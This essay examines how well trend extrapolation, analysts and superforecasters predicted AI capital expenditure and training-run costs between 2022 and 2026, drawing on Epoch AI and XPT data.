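In December 2025, Goldman Sachs looked at earlier technology booms and found that capex of $700 billion in 2026 would match the peak of the late-1990s telecom boom as a share of the economy. That comparison came closer than the consensus forecast. A forecaster could have made a similar comparison in 2022 to judge how large an AI boom might become, but not to predict when one would start.

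### When extrapolation works

Epoch AI's extrapolation to $770 billion of capex for 2026 has turned out closer than the company statements and analysts' projections of the time. Its projection for the first quarter, made in February 2026, was closer still, at $155.1 billion compared with actual spending of $156.1 billion.

Across the 38 resolved XPT questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extrapolated the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

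Extrapolation works less well when a trend changes. The table shows the simplest extrapolation of hyperscaler capex, which assumes that each year's growth equals the previous year's. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 apply 20% growth to Vanguard's totals, and the one for 2026 is from December 2025.

| Year | Growth in the previous year | Extrapolation | Analysts' consensus | Outcome |
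| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 21% | 193 | – | 154 |
| 2024 | −3% | 149 | 185 | 241 |
| 2025 | 56% | 377 | 289 | 416 |
| 2026 | 73% | 718 | 527 | 777 (latest consensus) |

For 2024, when growth accelerated, extrapolation was 38% too low and the analysts' forecasts were 23% too low. For 2025 and 2026, extrapolation was less than 10% too low, while the analysts' forecasts were about 30% too low.

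This pattern occurs because, once companies have ordered chips and started building data centres, those decisions determine much of the next year's spending. Analysts who expect growth to fall back to normal underestimate how long the fast growth will last. But at the start of a surge the cause is new, so past data contain little or no trace of it. Chip sales are a more extreme example. Extending the slow growth of 2022 would have predicted sales of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2023, but Nvidia sold 450,000.

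Extrapolating from a longer period can help. Capex grew 28% a year from 2020 to 2022, and extending that rate would have produced a forecast of $261 billion for 2024, 8% too high. The hardest part is then deciding whether the latest year is noise or the start of something new.

An average score over many questions can hide how badly extrapolation does when a trend breaks. If trends continue on 35 questions and break on three, extrapolation will probably score well overall and do badly on those three.

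### What was foreseeable

Nearly all forecasters, even the superforecasters, correctly expected the largest training run to cost more in 2024 than in 2022, but they disagreed about how much more.

Forecasters could also have estimated the rough cost of the largest run from published trends. By 2022 Epoch AI had found that training compute was doubling about every six months. If the price of compute halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the cost of the largest run would triple each year. At that rate, the $10 million that some XPT teams took as the current cost would grow to about $115 million by the end of 2024. The same calculation starting from GPT-3 in 2020, at $1.7 million to $4.6 million, gives $240 million to $680 million. Both estimates are above the superforecasters' range, and the second includes the actual cost of about $320 million.

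A forecaster in October 2022 had good reason to doubt that this trend would continue, given how little the published runs had grown. But giving it a probability clearly above 5% was enough to push the top of a 90% range beyond $100 million. I think the superforecasters' clearest mistake was not setting the top of their range that high, and they could have avoided it without knowing about ChatGPT or GPT-4.

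The timing was much harder to foresee. Jones expected the rush earlier than it came, and Kokotajlo expected the influx of capital later. Branwen expected large companies to withhold their models from the public for fear of embarrassment. In a later note, Branwen calls that the most important wrong prediction of the 2022 essay and compares ChatGPT's release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States into a space race. Branwen writes that such moments are "impossible to predict" and that nobody inside or outside OpenAI expected a slightly better model with a convenient website to become so popular.

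A forecaster in 2022 could have put a probability on an AI product setting off a spending race, even without being able to predict the month. Someone who thought there was a 15% chance of this each year would have given it about a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2024.

Forecasters had the least evidence about what share of total investment would go to a single training run. Jones imagined a $1 billion run, or 1% of yearly capex and research budgets of very roughly $100 billion. In the year to mid-2024, the hyperscalers spent $357 billion on capex and research, and OpenAI's most expensive run of 2024 cost about $390 million, or 0.1% of that.

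One reason is that people in 2020 thought running a model was almost free. Jones estimated that a dollar would buy 500 pages of output from GPT-3, and saw no serious obstacle even if a model 1,000 times larger cost $2 a page. At 500 pages per dollar, serving one page a day to a billion people would cost $2 million a day, and the total would exceed the cost of training GPT-3 within three days. The low price per page was public in 2020, but nobody could have worked out the number of users from a scaling law.
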